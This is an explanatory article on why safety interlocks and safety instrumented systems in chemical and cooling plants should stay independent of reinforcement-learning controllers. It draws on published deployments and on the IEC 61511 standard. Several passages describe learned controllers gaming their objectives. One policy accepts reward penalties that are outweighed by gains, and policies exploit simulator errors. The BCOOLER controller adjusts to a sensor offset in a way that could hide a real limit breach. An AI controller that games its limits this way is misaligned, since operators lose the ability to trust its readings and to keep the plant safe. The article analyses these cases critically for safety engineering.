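# Keeping safety interlocks independent of reinforcement learning controllers in industrial plants

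## How a plant is controlled and how it is protected

Chemical plants, refineries, boiler houses and large cooling systems run under automatic control. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures, flows and levels. Computers compare the measurements with target values and adjust valves, pumps and fans to reduce the difference. Plants whose contents can burn, explode or poison people have a second set of instruments, whose only function is to stop the process when ordinary control has failed to keep it within safe limits.

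For decades engineers wrote the rules in the control computers and tuned them by hand. Some companies now let a controller choose the targets or move the valves after training it by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Engineers then have to decide what must stay separate from that controller so that the plant still stops safely when the controller does something nobody foresaw. People often confuse three safeguards when they discuss this. Engineers can train the controller to respect limits, add software that checks each action it chooses, and install a protection system that works even if the training and the check both fail.

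### One vessel and its layers

Suppose a closed steel vessel holds a flammable solvent. A pump pushes solvent in through a feed valve, and the downstream process draws it out at a rate that varies through the day. A level transmitter measures how full the vessel is. The target is 60%, an alarm sounds at 80%, and a high-level trip shuts off the feed at 90%. The numbers are invented, but the case is close to the solvent tank in *Engineering 101*, a primer from the engineering firm E2G.

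Safety engineers think of the defences as layers, each acting if the ones before it fail. *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, a guide from the control equipment maker ABB, lists the layers that prevent an accident in order: process design, normal operation, operator intervention and automatic shutdown. Relief valves, dikes and emergency response follow, to limit the damage.

Process design can protect a plant without measuring or moving anything. If everything in the supply tank fits into the vessel's spare room, no controller can overfill the vessel from that tank. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* calls this approach inherently safer design, which means reducing or removing a hazard instead of managing it. In practice, though, the solvent usually comes from a tank much bigger than the vessel.

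In ordinary control, the level transmitter sends the control computer a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, so a vessel 60% full reads as 13.6. An empty vessel reads as 4 milliamps rather than 0 so that it can be distinguished from a broken wire. The computer compares the reading with the target, called the setpoint, and opens or closes the feed valve a little. Standards call this equipment the basic process control system (BPCS). In a large plant it is usually a distributed control system (DCS), in which many controllers share a network and operator screens. Britain's safety regulator, the HSE, notes in *Control systems* that companies install process control mainly for economic reasons. Angela Summers, a member of the committee behind the process industry's main safety standard, explains in *The evolution of plant automation* that engineers often configure control functions to keep the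 plant running after a fault is detected.

At 80% the alarm alerts the operator, who reads the screen, works out what is going on, and closes the feed valve by hand or stops the pump. This layer depends on the operator having time and attention to spare. During an upset, a badly designed alarm system can produce so many alerts that nobody can respond to any of them. The alarm is also typically software on top of the DCS, as E2G notes, so it can fail when the DCS does.

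At 90% the safety instrumented system, or SIS, takes over. An SIS has its own sensors, logic and valves or breakers. On the vessel that means a second level transmitter, a small safety computer (the "logic solver") and a separate shutoff valve in the feed line. E2G's design uses two shutoff valves in series, so that either one can stop the flow. The logic solver follows one simple rule, which is to close the valve if the level is at or above 90%. Each protective action, from sensor to valve, is called a safety instrumented function, or SIF, and an SIS may have many of them. The forced move to the safe state is called a trip.

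A demand is an occasion when the plant reaches a condition in which a SIF must act. AIChE's glossary also defines it as "an opportunity to act, and thus, to fail." An SIS may go months or years without a demand, and a fault in it can remain unnoticed all that time, so technicians have to test it. Most SISs are also built to fail towards safety. For example, if the power or air supply is lost, a spring closes the shutoff valve.

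If the shutoff valve sticks, the vessel fills to the top and the pump starts to raise the pressure. A relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes its spring, with no need for a signal or a computer. A dike, which is a low wall around the vessel, holds whatever spills. By then the plant has lost solvent and a fire may have started, but the vessel has not burst.

### Three ways to decide where the valve goes

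A learned controller belongs in the ordinary control layer, where it joins or replaces two older methods.

The commonest is PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative. Let *e* be the error, meaning the setpoint minus the measured level. The valve position *u* is then

u = u₀ + K_P · e + K_I · (sum of e over time) + K_D · (rate of change of e)

where u₀ is the valve's usual position and an engineer picks the three gains K. Say the valve normally sits 40% open, K_P is 2 and the level has dropped to 55%. The error is 5 points, so the proportional term opens the valve to 50%. If the process downstream now draws so much that the valve must stay at 50%, a purely proportional controller leaves the level at 55% for good. The integral term cures that. It keeps growing as long as any error remains, and stops only when the level is back at 60%. Most chemical plants set K_D to zero and use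 the other two terms, according to Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*.

Engineers can handle limits directly by combining several PID loops. Brandner and Lucia also hold that PID control can deal with limits only indirectly, through tuning, but that is true only of a single loop. In *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026), an operator sets the opening of an oil well's feed valve while a pressure controller calculates the largest opening that keeps the well above 170 bar. A selector then passes on the smaller of the two values. This arrangement needs no model of the plant.

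Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant. At every time step it simulates the plant some way ahead, searches for the sequence of valve moves that gives the best result within limits written explicitly into the calculation, carries out the first move, and starts again from fresh measurements. The version that Brandner and Lucia used as their benchmark looked 15 minutes ahead, in 30 steps of 30 seconds. Its weak point is the model, because errors in it degrade the control and a very detailed one can take too long to solve.

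Reinforcement learning moves the search for good actions to an earlier time. Four terms describe it. The *state* is what the controller receives: the level, how fast it is changing, the outflow, perhaps the price of power. The *action* is what it puts out, such as a valve position. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, and the *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, nowadays usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected total

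r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99 and one step a minute, a reward 100 minutes away has about 37% of its face value. Control engineers often minimise a cost instead, as do Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, but the mathematics is the same with the sign reversed.

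To find better actions, the program has to try some whose results it cannot yet predict, which is called exploration. On a real vessel, exploration would sooner or later mean opening the feed valve wide at 88% full, so engineers mostly train the program in a simulator. Bloor and colleagues describe a two-stage method that trains the policy at length on an approximate model and then lets it adjust to the true plant. Engineers can also use logged data from past operation. This data is safe to learn from, but it contains few records near 90%, where the data matters, because operators have spent years keeping the vessel away from that level.

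After training, the policy maps each new set of measurements to an action. Unlike MPC, it does not look ahead and check the limits at each step. Brandner and Lucia report that, in practice, limits mostly enter as penalties in the reward, so they affect the policy only by lowering its reward during training. Standard reinforcement learning also lacks two guarantees that control engineers are used to: that the loop is stable, and that it settles exactly on its setpoint, as a well-tuned PID loop does because of its integral term.

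### Where the learned controller sits

There are two main places to put a reinforcement learning policy in a plant's control system. The policy can choose setpoints and leave the valves to conventional loops. For example, it might enter 72% where an engineer used to enter 60%, and the PID controller would then adjust the feed valve to reach that setpoint. Or the policy can replace the PID controller and move the feed valve itself.

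Many plants already set targets from above with real-time optimisation, a program that calculates the most profitable steady conditions every few hours or days and passes them down as setpoints. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) review heating and cooling plant in buildings in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, and list two further options, in which the policy tunes a PID controller's gains or works together with MPC. They stress that the physical loop stays the same in every case and only the point of intervention changes. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu (2026) uses a simulated industrial benchmark to argue for a split in which a policy finds good operating values and a plain PID controller applies them.

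The most informative comparison is Brandner and Lucia's simulation of a reactor that makes polymer in batches. They trained 288 policies, using many different training settings, to move the inputs directly. Only 58 finished all 50 test batches, and only two of those broke limits in fewer than 5% of the states they passed through. The better of the two broke them in 1.54% and was slower than a recipe tuned by hand. Policies that instead set the recipe's numbers and the PID gains broke no limits in the test batches and finished more than an hour sooner than the manual recipe. This was one simulated reactor, and the successful policies started from a structure that experts had already made workable, but the result is a fair reason to prefer the upper position when there is a choice.

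A policy in the upper position can still cause harm, because a PID controller will track a setpoint of 95% as closely as one of 60% unless the DCS is configured to reject it. The trip at 90% serves the same purpose wherever the policy is placed.

### Why an optimiser raises the question

A plant tends to be most profitable when it runs close to a limit. Skogestad calls a limit where the plant should run for best economy an "active constraint", and the distance kept from it "back-off", which good control makes as small as possible. *Surrogate-Based Optimization Techniques for Process Systems Engineering* (2024) goes further and states that every process in practice runs at the limit of at least one constraint. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) gives an example from antibody manufacture, where the best value of one product property is 35%, which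 is also the lowest acceptable value. Product below 35% is scrap, and a safety margin above it costs money every hour.

That is a quality limit, and crossing it hurts nobody, but the same incentive applies to the vessel. Suppose a fuller vessel lets the plant ride out gaps in supply, so an optimiser raises the level setpoint from 60% to 78%. If the feed valve then jams open and the level climbs one point a minute, it reaches the trip point in 12 minutes instead of 30. Normal fluctuations now also set off the alarm at 80%, and operators who hear it every hour stop hurrying to respond. The layers of protection in front of the SIS are now weaker, although no rule has been broken.

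A reward also discourages only the harms its designers thought to include. Brandner and Lucia had to penalise large jumps in the inputs, since jerky control can damage the equipment. If the vessel's reward favours a high level and penalises time above 80% but ignores wear, a policy that constantly moves the feed valve to hold the level at 79.9% scores very well until the valve sticks. A penalty can also be outweighed. If a minute above 80% loses 5 points and gains 8, the best policy goes above 80%.

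The last difficulty is that a controller can meet conditions its training never covered. Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026), in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, trained two models on data from a simulated vinyl acetate plant with a single known optimum. One model had the known chemistry and mass balances built in, and the other was a neural network with almost no physics. Both matched the plant's measurements closely. When the researchers used each model to search for the most profitable operating point, they found many false ones. The worst cost close to 30% of the profit with the physics-based model and over 50% with the neural network. The experiment measured lost profit, not accidents, and involved no reinforcement learning. But a policy trained in a simulator built from plant data can exploit the same kind of errors, and a good fit to past data will not reveal them. The plant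 also keeps changing after the controller is installed. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, list drifting data, missing inputs and altered neighbouring software among the problems for trained models in operation.

Controllers that do not learn can fail this way too. If the level transmitter freezes at 55%, the PID controller receives a constant error of 5 points. Its integral term grows, the feed valve opens fully, and the vessel overfills. Summers writes that failures in the ordinary control system often cause demands on the SIS, and HSE tells analysts to count a control failure as part of how an accident starts, not as protection against it. An engineer can work out the PID controller's response to a frozen transmitter with a short hand calculation, but mostly has to find a neural network's response by testing one fault at a time. In guidance that dates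 from when parts of the basic safety standard were still in draft, HSE already classed a learning system in direct control of a process as "novel" and asked for a proper assessment of its risks.

### Two things called an interlock

The word "interlock" has several meanings, which makes the usual reassurance that a learned controller runs behind interlocks ambiguous. AIChE's entry for the word includes a protective response to an out-of-limit condition, an instrument that stops one part of a process from running unless another part is running, and two pieces of metal that grip each other. The abbreviation SIS, now short for "safety instrumented system", once stood for "safety interlock system". GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* recounts that a 1993 guideline used the earlier name, but some members of an American standards committee objected that interlocks were only one kind of safety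 control, and the committee settled on "instrumented", which kept the initials.

HSE distinguishes interlocks from trips, although in everyday use "interlock" means either. A trip responds to the state of the plant and should normally stay tripped until somebody resets it. An interlock blocks a command that could start a hazard, such as starting the feed pump while the vessel is nearly full, and clears by itself once the condition has passed.

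An interlock's location matters more when the controller is learned. An engineer can add a line of logic to the DCS that closes the feed valve when the reading goes above 85%. That interlock uses the same transmitter, control system and valve as the policy. If the transmitter freezes at 55%, the interlock never acts, and if the feed valve jams open, the interlock can't close it. The SIF at 90% uses the second transmitter, the safety computer and the separate shutoff valve, so neither fault disables it, provided the two systems share no parts.

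*Safety Controls, Alarms, and Interlocks As IPLs* reports that *Guidelines for Independent Protection Layers and Initiating Events* puts interlocks and the SIS in separate categories of safeguard. Summers explains that the ordinary control system may perform some safety functions, but they receive little credit, and it may not perform a SIF that has a rated integrity level. The line of logic at 85% is still worth having, because it catches many excursions before they become demands on the SIS. However, it is part of a system that, according to Summers, changes almost endlessly unless it is firmly managed, with specialists installing new control algorithms while the plant runs. The engineer who loads a new version of the policy may well be able to edit the interlock too.

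## Learned controllers in service and the limits placed around them

Only a few companies have published details of a learned controller running real equipment, and most of them either sell the controller or are satisfied customers. Their accounts are still the best evidence of where engineers set the controller's limits and what happens when someone switches it off.

Much of what vendors describe as AI for process plants only gives advice. Yokogawa (2022), the Japanese control-system maker, lists three uses for its reinforcement learning software: suggesting a setpoint to an operator, entering a setpoint into an existing control loop, and setting a valve opening directly. An operator can ignore a suggested temperature that makes no sense, but when the software enters the value itself, which engineers call closed-loop control, only the limits built into the plant can block a bad one.

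### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The chemical industry's best-documented case of a learned controller in service is at a distillation column in the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which belonged to JSR until April 2022. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Distillation separates liquids by their boiling points, and butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the substances mixed with it, so the column needs a steady liquid level and carefully adjusted heat. Waste heat from other parts of the plant supplies some of it, and steam supplies the rest.

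Two valves determine how much waste heat the column takes in. Operators used to adjust both by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored trade-press report. Sudden changes in air temperature from rain or snow could upset the balance. In *From Automation to Autonomy*, a Yokogawa slide deck, Chai (2026) adds that a PID loop controlled the liquid level, and that earlier attempts to automate the column with model predictive control and with fixed rules had failed. ENEOS picked the column because those attempts had failed. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager in its production technology department, told a Yokogawa conference that the company did not want to replace conventional control where it already worked well.

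The policy sets the openings of the two valves directly, with no PID controller in between. Most of the policies in Brandner and Lucia's simulated reactor failed when used this way, but the job in Yokkaichi was slower and narrower, since the policy replaced a person who acted about four times an hour. ENEOS and Yokogawa report how often the operators acted, but not how often the policy does.

Yokogawa developed the training algorithm, factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Its main attraction is that it needs few trials, 30 to 40 learning cycles by Chai's count, all of which took place in a simulator of the plant.

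The project began in August 2020, and the policy did not control the column by itself until January 2022. Engineers first tested it on past operating data, looking in particular at what it would have done when problems occurred. They then fed it live data and checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers could not explain its behaviour, or could not see a clear saving in energy, they went back to training it.

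For the next six months, the policy only gave advice. Operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. According to Sakura, this long review reduced the risk and helped operators understand the policy. It is a sensible precaution, but it is a better test of single recommendations than of long unsupervised runs. When an operator rejects a recommendation, the column moves to a state that the policy alone would not have reached, so nobody sees what a series of bad moves would have done.

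The policy ran the two valves in closed loop for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Control Global reports no manual takeover and no off-specification product. The policy went back into service in April, after a maintenance shutdown, and worked through a year in which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) announced in March 2023 that ENEOS had formally adopted it. Sakura said in 2026 that the policy had been in operation for more than four years without problems related to the model. A later section uses statistics to examine how much such a record proves about rare failures.

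Sakura told the conference that "rule-based limits" constrained the policy and that the existing DCS alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active. Neither company has published the limits. In Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say the policy operates within 5% either side of the target level, and that they would like to narrow this to about 2%. The 5% band could be a limit the DCS enforces, or just a description of how well the policy holds the level. Only an enforced limit would still hold if the policy went wrong.

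*Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, reports a 40% cut in the column's steam consumption. A footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement applies the figure more narrowly, to the steam "previously used to maintain the liquid level". The saving was measured against earlier manual operation rather than in a side-by-side trial of the two methods. A large saving is still plausible on a column where people had been balancing waste heat by hand.

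The companies' accounts are harder to reconcile on whether the policy stayed the same. Yokogawa wrote in its 2023 announcement that the same model could remain in use after ENEOS modified the plant during a shutdown. The customer story describes a new version "with even higher stability", which Yokogawa had modified using data from ENEOS. That version went into service in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day test. Chai's slides list zero model changes and note that the model "learned new process dynamics" after a plant modification in the second year. These statements might refer to different shutdowns. But the four years of service are evidence about a single policy only if it stayed the same throughout, and if engineers changed it, each new version needed its own review as a change to the plant.

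### From one column to a standard product

Yokogawa's next large deployment is at Fadhili, an Aramco gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several FKDPP policies control the removal of acid gas. The plant washes natural gas with an amine solution, which absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, and then heats the solution with steam to drive those gases off so that it can be reused. Yokogawa (2025) describes this as direct, autonomous control rather than advice. Engineers trained the policies in a simulator and introduced them in three phases, each covering more of the process, until they reached its core.

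In initial results, the plant used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and needed far fewer manual interventions. Yokogawa said a detailed evaluation was still under way. Amine and steam clean the gas, so a policy that uses less of both may be cutting waste or may be running closer to the purity limit. Yokogawa reports that the process became more stable, which suggests that the policy cut waste, but gives no figures for the purity of the treated gas. Hydrogen sulphide is poisonous in small amounts, so this use is more hazardous than recovering waste heat in Yokkaichi. Yokogawa's only comment on protection is that it connected the policies to its CENTUM control system "to leverage the safety functions of the existing plant". It does not describe those functions, the limits on the policies, or what takes over from them.

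Vendors also mention a project that is still a plan. In slides, Chai describes a collaboration with the petrochemical company Borouge at Ruwais as "set to deliver" the industry's first AI-driven control room, which is not evidence that a learned policy moves any valve there.

On 19 November 2026, Yokogawa began selling CENTUM R7.02, a version of its main product, the CENTUM DCS, with AI functions as standard. The announcement's Japanese title, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), describes a system that "supports" AI control and "carries" AI estimation. AI estimation is a software sensor that calculates a quantity such as product concentration from temperatures, pressures and flows.

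Which computer runs the policy matters when designing safeguards. Donepudi and colleagues describe running it on a separate machine, the Control AI Station, which sits above the controllers in the plant's network and exchanges values with the DCS through OPC, a common industrial data link. If that machine stops, the DCS can carry on, provided engineers have configured what it should do when no new value arrives.

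R7.02 may work differently. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) reports that the policy now runs as an "AI control block" inside the field control station, the same controller that executes the PID loops, and that operators monitor it on their usual screens, as they would a PID loop. Le Fil IA is a French news site whose articles are written by AI agents and published without human review, so an engineer should check this against Yokogawa's technical manuals before relying on it. If the report is right, the new arrangement removes a data link that could fail, but a single fault in the field control station could disable the policy, the loops that ought to replace it, and any interlocks programmed into the same station.

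### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016 Google began using a program to recommend settings for the cooling equipment in its data centres, and operators decided whether to apply them. The operators found that this took too much effort and asked whether the program could apply the settings itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting closed-loop system, which by then was running in several data centres.

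Every five minutes, the cloud-based program receives readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use. The program drops any combination whose effects it cannot predict with enough confidence, then picks from the rest the one that should use the least energy within a set of safety constraints.

The chosen settings then go through what Google calls two-layer verification. The program checks them against a list of constraints that the data centre's operators wrote, and the local control system checks them against its own list when they arrive on site. The second check runs on different equipment, so a bug in the cloud software would not disable it. Google also confined the program to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, even though this reduced the savings. Gasparik and colleagues expected to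 widen that range as the technology matured.

Gasparik and colleagues report that energy savings rose from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months, measured as energy per unit of cooling against a historical baseline. This is weak evidence for the size of the effect, because cooling takes less energy in cold weather whatever controls it, and one operator particularly praised how the program took advantage of winter conditions. Gasparik and colleagues do not explain whether the baseline allows for the season.

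It is not settled whether the data-centre controller used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) leaves the data centres off its list of confirmed cases for lack of a primary source showing a reinforcement learning controller rather than a predictive one. However, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, call their method reinforcement learning and describe its core as similar to the data-centre algorithm. The label makes little difference to the design of limits, because in both cases the choice of settings depends on trained networks' predictions, and something else has to catch the wrong choices.

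### Two buildings, alternate days

Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-controls supplier Trane Technologies tested a controller called BCOOLER on a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each site has a chiller plant, which cools water and pumps it around the buildings. Normally a set of fixed rules, called the sequence of operations, determines which machines run and at what setpoints.

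Every five minutes, BCOOLER chose 12 values, including a water temperature for each of three chillers, the flow of water to the cooling towers, and the number of pumps and towers running. Each value had a permitted range, such as 40 to 52°F (roughly 4 to 11°C) for the chiller temperatures. Conventional control loops then worked to reach the setpoints, so BCOOLER operated above them, although it could also start and stop equipment. The building management system ran its own safety checks on BCOOLER's values and could change them before passing them on.

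The controller works by search, first generating up to 100,000 combinations of the 12 values, all of which satisfy the 59 limits on actions. Luo and colleagues could guarantee that these limits were met because checking them takes only arithmetic on values the program already has.

Ten neural networks then predict what each combination would do over the next 15 minutes. They predict energy use and also 24 readings that have limits of their own, such as the temperature of the water supplied to the buildings. The program keeps a combination only if, for every such reading,

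μ + α·σ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, u is the limit, and α is a caution factor, here set to 1. (For a lower limit the signs reverse.) Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F and the average prediction is 44.6. If the networks nearly agree, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the total is 44.8 and the combination survives. With a standard deviation of 0.6 the total is 45.2, and the program discards it. The less the networks agree, the more room the filter leaves below the limit.

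The program usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again penalizing those on which the networks disagree. In 5% of cases it explores, favouring combinations on which the networks disagree because the networks can learn from trying them. The team had no accurate simulator of either plant, so the program explored on the real equipment and the networks retrained daily on the results. This was acceptable because, according to Luo and colleagues, the cooling system was allowed a small amount of violation of the 24 limits, which few chemical plants could permit.

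The 24 limits hold only if the predictions are right, and early versions of BCOOLER had prediction errors that would have made the filter useless. The team had trained the networks on records of operation under the fixed rules. Many settings never changed in those records, so the networks learned to predict from the weather and the load and made almost no use of the actions. If the predicted water temperature is the same for all 100,000 combinations, a filter passes all of them or none. The usual measure of prediction error did not reveal the problem because the predictions fitted the records well.

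The team found the fault by changing one action at a time and comparing the change in the prediction with what engineers expected. For instance, running too many chillers at low load should waste energy. The team turned a few dozen such relationships into tests and relied mainly on the combined score when deciding whether to deploy a new model. They also gave each network fewer inputs and stopped training on the old records, even though these outnumbered BCOOLER's own data by about ten to one.

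The trials give much better evidence about savings than the other deployments do. BCOOLER and the fixed rules ran each plant on alternate days for three months, so both had similar weather and weeks. The researchers left out the two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's effects were still present, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. BCOOLER saved 9% at one site and 13% at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the 9% figure for the campus and the 13% figure for the mixed-use complex.

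Trane had tuned the fixed rules beforehand, so the savings over an ordinary plant would probably be larger. But the tests ran between seasons, and the savings shrank in hot weather and at high load, when the machines run close to capacity and the controller has fewer options. The team also fixed software during the trials and could not test which parts of the design had produced the savings. The 2026 survey still describes the work as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

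BCOOLER stayed within its 24 limits most of the time, at about the same rate as the fixed rules.

### When no action is allowed, and when a sensor is wrong

At some five-minute steps, BCOOLER produced no action because the filters had removed every candidate. Luo and colleagues traced this to contradictory limits. Facility managers can easily tell whether a given situation is acceptable, but they had never before had to write down every rule in advance as a set of inequalities. Some of the inequalities depended on values the managers had chosen themselves, and one temperature limit depended on six other quantities, a mix of measurements and these chosen values. With 59 limits on actions and 24 on readings, nobody could see by inspection whether an acceptable combination would always exist.

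The researchers found another sign of the same trouble when they compared BCOOLER's choices with those of the fixed rules. Several times, BCOOLER's limits had stopped it from taking an action that the rules had taken. The team and Trane then relaxed the limits. This was reasonable for limits on comfort and efficiency, and the actions had already proved tolerable under the old rules. But it means people who wanted BCOOLER to perform well also helped decide how tight its limits should be. Google similarly plans to widen the range in its data centres. A reactor's pressure limit should not be adjusted in this way.

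Bad measurements also caused problems. The historical and live data contained missing values, physically impossible readings, sudden jumps, and sensors stuck at one value. Some sensors reported in different units from the constants in the limits. A limit of 45 gives no protection if whoever set it meant Fahrenheit and the sensor reports Celsius. Automatic checks caught many of these problems during operation and filled short gaps with a recent reading. Engineers found others only by watching BCOOLER closely or seeing that the building system had removed it from control.

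Sensors also drifted out of calibration, and BCOOLER learned to compensate. In one case, the 45°F limit applied to a sensor in the main supply pipe, but each chiller used its own sensor, which read 2°F higher. A chiller set to 45°F therefore produced water that the main sensor measured as 43°F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor's reading to exactly 45°F.

Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it did improve energy use. But BCOOLER could not determine which of the two sensors was wrong. If the main sensor had been reading 2°F low, the same adjustment would have sent water at 47°F into the buildings while every limit appeared to be met. When a learned controller runs right up to a limit, staying within it depends entirely on the sensor's accuracy, and a check that uses the same sensor has the same error.

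### Switching off

The appendix to the paper by Luo and colleagues gives the fullest of these accounts of how control passed to BCOOLER and back. The fixed rules controlled the plant by default. BCOOLER sent recommendations, but they had no effect until an operator of the building management system flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or if it failed to produce an action because of a software fault or conflicting limits. The researchers and Trane, the building system's provider, could each disable BCOOLER whenever they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. After that, Trane had to flip the switch again by hand before BCOOLER could resume. In its guidance, HSE asks for the same kind of reset after a trip.

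Luo and colleagues do not report how many times BCOOLER was removed from control in either trial, or how long each interruption lasted. The rate of automatic removals would show how often the limits inside the policy had failed, which cannot be inferred from the average energy saving.

A fallback controller also has to start from whatever state the learned controller left. The researchers excluded the two hours after each scheduled handover because effects could carry over. Those handovers took place on ordinary days, but when a broken limit triggers the switch, the fixed rules take over a plant that is already too warm or has too little flow. In a building, they usually have time to recover. In a fast chemical process, the same design would need a lower threshold for the switch to give the fallback controller time to act before the plant reached a trip.

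Google's operators can leave AI control at any time, and the local rules then resume. Operators at Yokkaichi can also stop the policy, and plant staff say the plant then returns to normal DCS operation. However, automatic control had never worked for the two waste-heat valves, and an operator used to adjust them every 15 minutes, so stopping the policy returns those valves to manual control.

That fallback worked well in 2022, when the operators had been doing the job for years. After four years of automatic operation, some may have had little practice. Staff also say that the policy works both valves at once, which a person cannot do, and sometimes makes moves nobody would have thought of. An operator who takes over during such a move has to work out what the policy was doing before deciding what to do next. Yokogawa mentions planned responses to AI system malfunctions but does not describe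 them, and neither company mentions regular practice in manual control.

Operators also hesitated to use the off switch. During the 35-day test, several phoned a member of the production team to ask whether they could stop the policy, because it was doing unfamiliar things with the valves. Staff describe this as early nervousness that later faded. It also shows that some operators did not feel free to stop the policy on their own judgement, at a time when stopping it would have ended a run that two companies hoped to announce as a world first. Before switching on the controller, a plant that counts the operator as a safeguard should settle whether operators may stop it without asking.

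### What the accounts reveal about the protection systems

Sakura told the conference that, for the Yokkaichi column, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." The published material supports that but is much vaguer about what the other barriers were. Plant staff mention that the plant has "safety instrumentation". Yokogawa writes in its 2022 announcement that existing interlocks and other safety functions kept the test safe, and that CENTUM works together with emergency shutoff devices and fire protection systems. Safety instrumented systems are named only in a footnote, as something CENTUM can operate alongside.

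Another footnote, evidently Yokogawa's, defines an interlock only as something that blocks a startup until set conditions are met. Such an interlock does not protect a column that is already running and slowly filling up.

Neither Gasparik and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues mention an SIS. The checks they describe belong to the cloud software or the local control system, both of which are ordinary control. The omission is understandable, because chillers generally have their own protective cut-outs and a cooling plant has less hazardous material to release than a chemical plant.

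The lack of published detail about interlocks is harder to excuse in the chemical cases. The Yokkaichi plant handles butadiene, which is highly flammable, and Fadhili handles hydrogen sulphide, so both almost certainly have a safety instrumented system with several safety functions. Neither Yokogawa nor its customers have published what those functions are, whether any acted while a policy was in control, or whether they share a transmitter or valve with the policy. An engineer who wanted to copy the Yokkaichi design would have to ask ENEOS which level transmitter the policy reads and whether a trip depends on the same one.

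## What makes a safety system independent of the controller

If a policy and a trip read the same level transmitter, a frozen reading can make the policy overfill the vessel and also keep the trip from acting. A safety instrumented function and the ordinary control system can also share the pipe their sensors sit on, a logic solver, a valve, air and power supplies, a network, an engineering workstation, and maintenance technicians. A learned controller can undo the separation at any of these points, often without anyone changing the safety instrumented system.

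### What IEC 61511 requires

IEC 61511 is the process industry's main safety standard. Its first part, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional safety* (2016), requires the safety instrumented system (SIS) to be separate and independent from the ordinary control system "to the extent that the safety integrity of the SIS is not compromised." The standard allows the two systems to share sensors, logic or valves if engineers can show that a failure of the ordinary control system would not disable a safety instrumented function (SIF), although E2G tells new engineers that the systems must not share them. Ed Marszal, who runs the safety consultancy Kenexis and has worked on the American standards committee since 1994, says the rule gets "watered down" as the text goes on.

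The firmest rule is that the control and safety systems may not share a device whose failure would both create a demand on a SIF and stop that SIF from working, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. According to Kenexis, agreeing in a meeting that the design is safe enough does not count. An accident normally requires a control failure and a separate SIF failure, but with such a shared device one failure is enough. Engineers therefore have to show that the dangerous failure rate of the device and its whole loop is lower than the accident rate the plant could tolerate. Marszal, who sells such calculations, finds that this usually costs more than buying a second device. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* also reports that the analysis can be extensive and usually ends in complete separation.

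The first edition, IEC (2003), made separation a requirement for the design of the ordinary control system, while the 2016 edition makes it a requirement for the design of the safety instrumented system (SIS). If a company adds a reinforcement learning policy ten years after installing the SIS, the project changes only the ordinary control system, and the company may not think to revisit the SIS design.

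Independence can be physical, functional or organisational. Physical independence means separate equipment, cables and cabinets, so that one fire or blown fuse does not disable both systems. Functional independence means that nothing the ordinary control system does, or fails to do, can change how the SIF acts. Organisational independence means that different people design, test and change the two systems. The vessel's second transmitter could have its own cable and still lack functional independence if someone could change its range from a DCS screen. It would lack organisational independence if one technician calibrated both transmitters, perhaps against the same faulty gauge.

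Using different technologies helps where separate equipment could fail for the same reason. For example, two radar gauges may both misread a layer of foam, while a float switch works on a different principle. HSE gives relief valves as an example of diverse technology and also recommends independent utilities, maintenance and test procedures.

### The sensor and its tapping point

Many transmitters measure through small pipes called impulse lines, which start at a hole in the vessel or main pipe called the tapping point. The Process Improvement Institute, a safety consultancy, counts the impulse line and the tapping point as part of the control loop. Two transmitters that share a tapping point are therefore not independent, since one plug of solids can block both. In 2003, IEC also told designers to consider plugging of relief valves and of safety instrumented system (SIS) sensors together,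 because the same deposits might disable both layers.

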